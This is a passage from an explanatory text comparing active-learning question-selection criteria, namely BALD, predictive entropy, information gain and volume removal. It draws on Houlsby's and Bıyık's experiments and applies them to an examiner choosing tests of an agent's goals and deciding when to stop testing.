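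1 − C / √(σ² + C²), where C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04.

| Variance of the learner's belief about f | Predictive entropy (bits) | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |

When the variance is large, f could be well above or well below 0, so the label would reveal a lot about it. As the learner collects labels in the noisy block, the variance shrinks and the BALD score falls toward zero, so the learner moves on. Predictive entropy doesn't fall in this way, so a learner that uses it can stay in the block. A larger committee doesn't help, because half its members will have a positive f and half a negative one, even if every f is close to 0. Their hard votes therefore split evenly, as in test D.

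On the checkerboard, where the labels have no noise, predictive entropy performed as well as BALD. The theory predicts this, because there is no within-hypothesis entropy to subtract.

The methods' results were much closer on real data than on the block in the middle. Houlsby and colleagues used eight standard classification datasets, including ones on wine, breast cancer and similar-looking letters, and three datasets of preferences. Predictive entropy did as well as BALD on many of them, which the researchers took as a sign that these datasets contain little noise. Predictive entropy and the committees needed slightly more data points than BALD to come within 2.5 percent of the accuracy that a learner gets from all the available data, and they needed more on at least three quarters of the classification problems.

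The method that came closest to BALD's performance chose points to reduce the expected number of classification errors. It needed a median of 1.4 more data points than BALD, but sometimes did as well or better. It also required far more computation and had to be given the test points in advance.

One weakness of BALD was that it sometimes chose the first few points badly, possibly because the researchers had fixed some of the model's settings in advance, which made its estimates too certain when there was very little data. They suggest picking those points at random. An examiner who is confident in untested assumptions about her hypothesized policies could have the same problem.

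The experiments also show that a poor approximation can make a criterion choose badly. The *informative vector machine* aims, like BALD, to reduce uncertainty about the model as quickly as possible, but it estimates that uncertainty differently. On the "block in the middle" dataset, it did badly even though it could see the labels before choosing. It chose mostly points from one class, which reduced its estimate quickly but taught it little.

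BALD's performance depends on how well the learner approximates its beliefs. On the cancer data, Houlsby and colleagues compared the point each approximation selected with the best point found by extensive simulation. The approximation used in their experiments selected a point that provided 7.5 percent less information than the best one. With a cruder but widely used approximation, the selected point provided about 42 percent less.

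### Questions for simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, which reaches its maximum when a question's options are identical. Each question offered two trajectories. The experiments covered four tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles.

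For each task, the researchers simulated 100 people with random reward weights, who answered according to the Boltzmann model. The robot chose its questions from a fixed set of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. The researchers measured learning by how closely the weights the robot considered likely matched the direction of the true ones. Information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks. It also did better in three of the tasks when the robot could instead search freely for trajectories.

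The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain, especially early on. They gave slightly more to random questions and many more to questions chosen by volume removal.

In some runs, people could also answer "About Equal". This improved volume removal because a question with identical options no longer gets the highest possible score, though its score is still close to the maximum. With the researchers' settings, a person who sees two identical trajectories answers "About Equal" with probability 0.46 and picks each trajectory with probability 0.27. This gives the question a volume score of 0.64, when the maximum for three possible answers is 0.67. A question that splits the hypotheses in half and that everyone answers with certainty scores only 0.50. Volume removal still ranks the useless question above the decisive one, which helps explain why information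 gain still performed better.

Whether a person chooses "About Equal" depends on how large a difference has to be before they notice it. In a further simulation, this threshold varied between people, and the robot had to learn it along with the reward weights. The robot learned more slowly than when it knew the threshold, but still faster than without the "About Equal" option. This is some evidence that a learner can cope with not knowing how reliably someone answers, as an examiner might have to if β is unknown.

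The user study involved 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method chose each one. After each question they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart.

People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They were also less likely to find the two options indistinguishable, and this difference was significant in the driving task (p < 0.05) and the tossing task (p < 0.005). At the end of those two tasks, they compared two trajectories, each based on what the robot had learned from one of the methods, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

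The study was small, and the researchers had participants rank the features of the task first so that their answers would be more consistent. People who had not thought about their preferences beforehand might answer less predictably than the robot's model assumes. The final comparison is still valuable because the participants judged the result directly, so it doesn't depend on that model.

These measurements don't capture one possible drawback of easy questions. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) cite later research in which such questions could mislead people into thinking the robot hadn't understood something it had learned. This matters when a person is teaching a robot, but not when an examiner is testing an agent that forms no opinion of the examiner.

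The 2020 paper also withdraws the 2019 paper's claim that choosing one question at a time by information gain is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. The proof needs a kind of diminishing returns that information gain lacks when each question depends on earlier answers. The case for choosing questions this way therefore relies more on the experiments.

### Knowing when to stop

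A learner that measures information gain can also use it to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues gave each question a cost and had the robot stop when no question's expected information gain exceeded its cost. They used 100 simulated people to set the costs and another 100 to test the rule. In all four tasks, the robot stopped close to the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest.

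An examiner can't use predictive entropy to decide when to stop testing. Test A always scores 1 bit, so an examiner who runs any test scoring above a threshold of, say, 0.15 bits would run A forever. A's mutual information is always zero, so an examiner using that measure would never run A at any threshold above zero.

Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that their stopping rule is optimal, but it only considers sequences of questions that the robot fixes in advance. An examiner who can decide what to do after each result may do better by continuing. Suppose there are two rare goals, each with probability 0.01. One test reveals whether the agent has either of them, which provides 0.141 bits of information. Another would tell the two apart, but its result is a coin toss under every other goal, so at the start it provides only 0.02 bits. If each test costs the equivalent of 0.15 bits, she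 would stop under the rule because neither test provides that much information.

But she could run the test for rare goals first and follow it with the other test only if the agent turns out to have one of them, which happens 2 percent of the time. This plan provides 0.161 bits on average and costs 0.153, so it is worth doing. So before she stops testing, she should check whether an unlikely result would make some other test much more informative.
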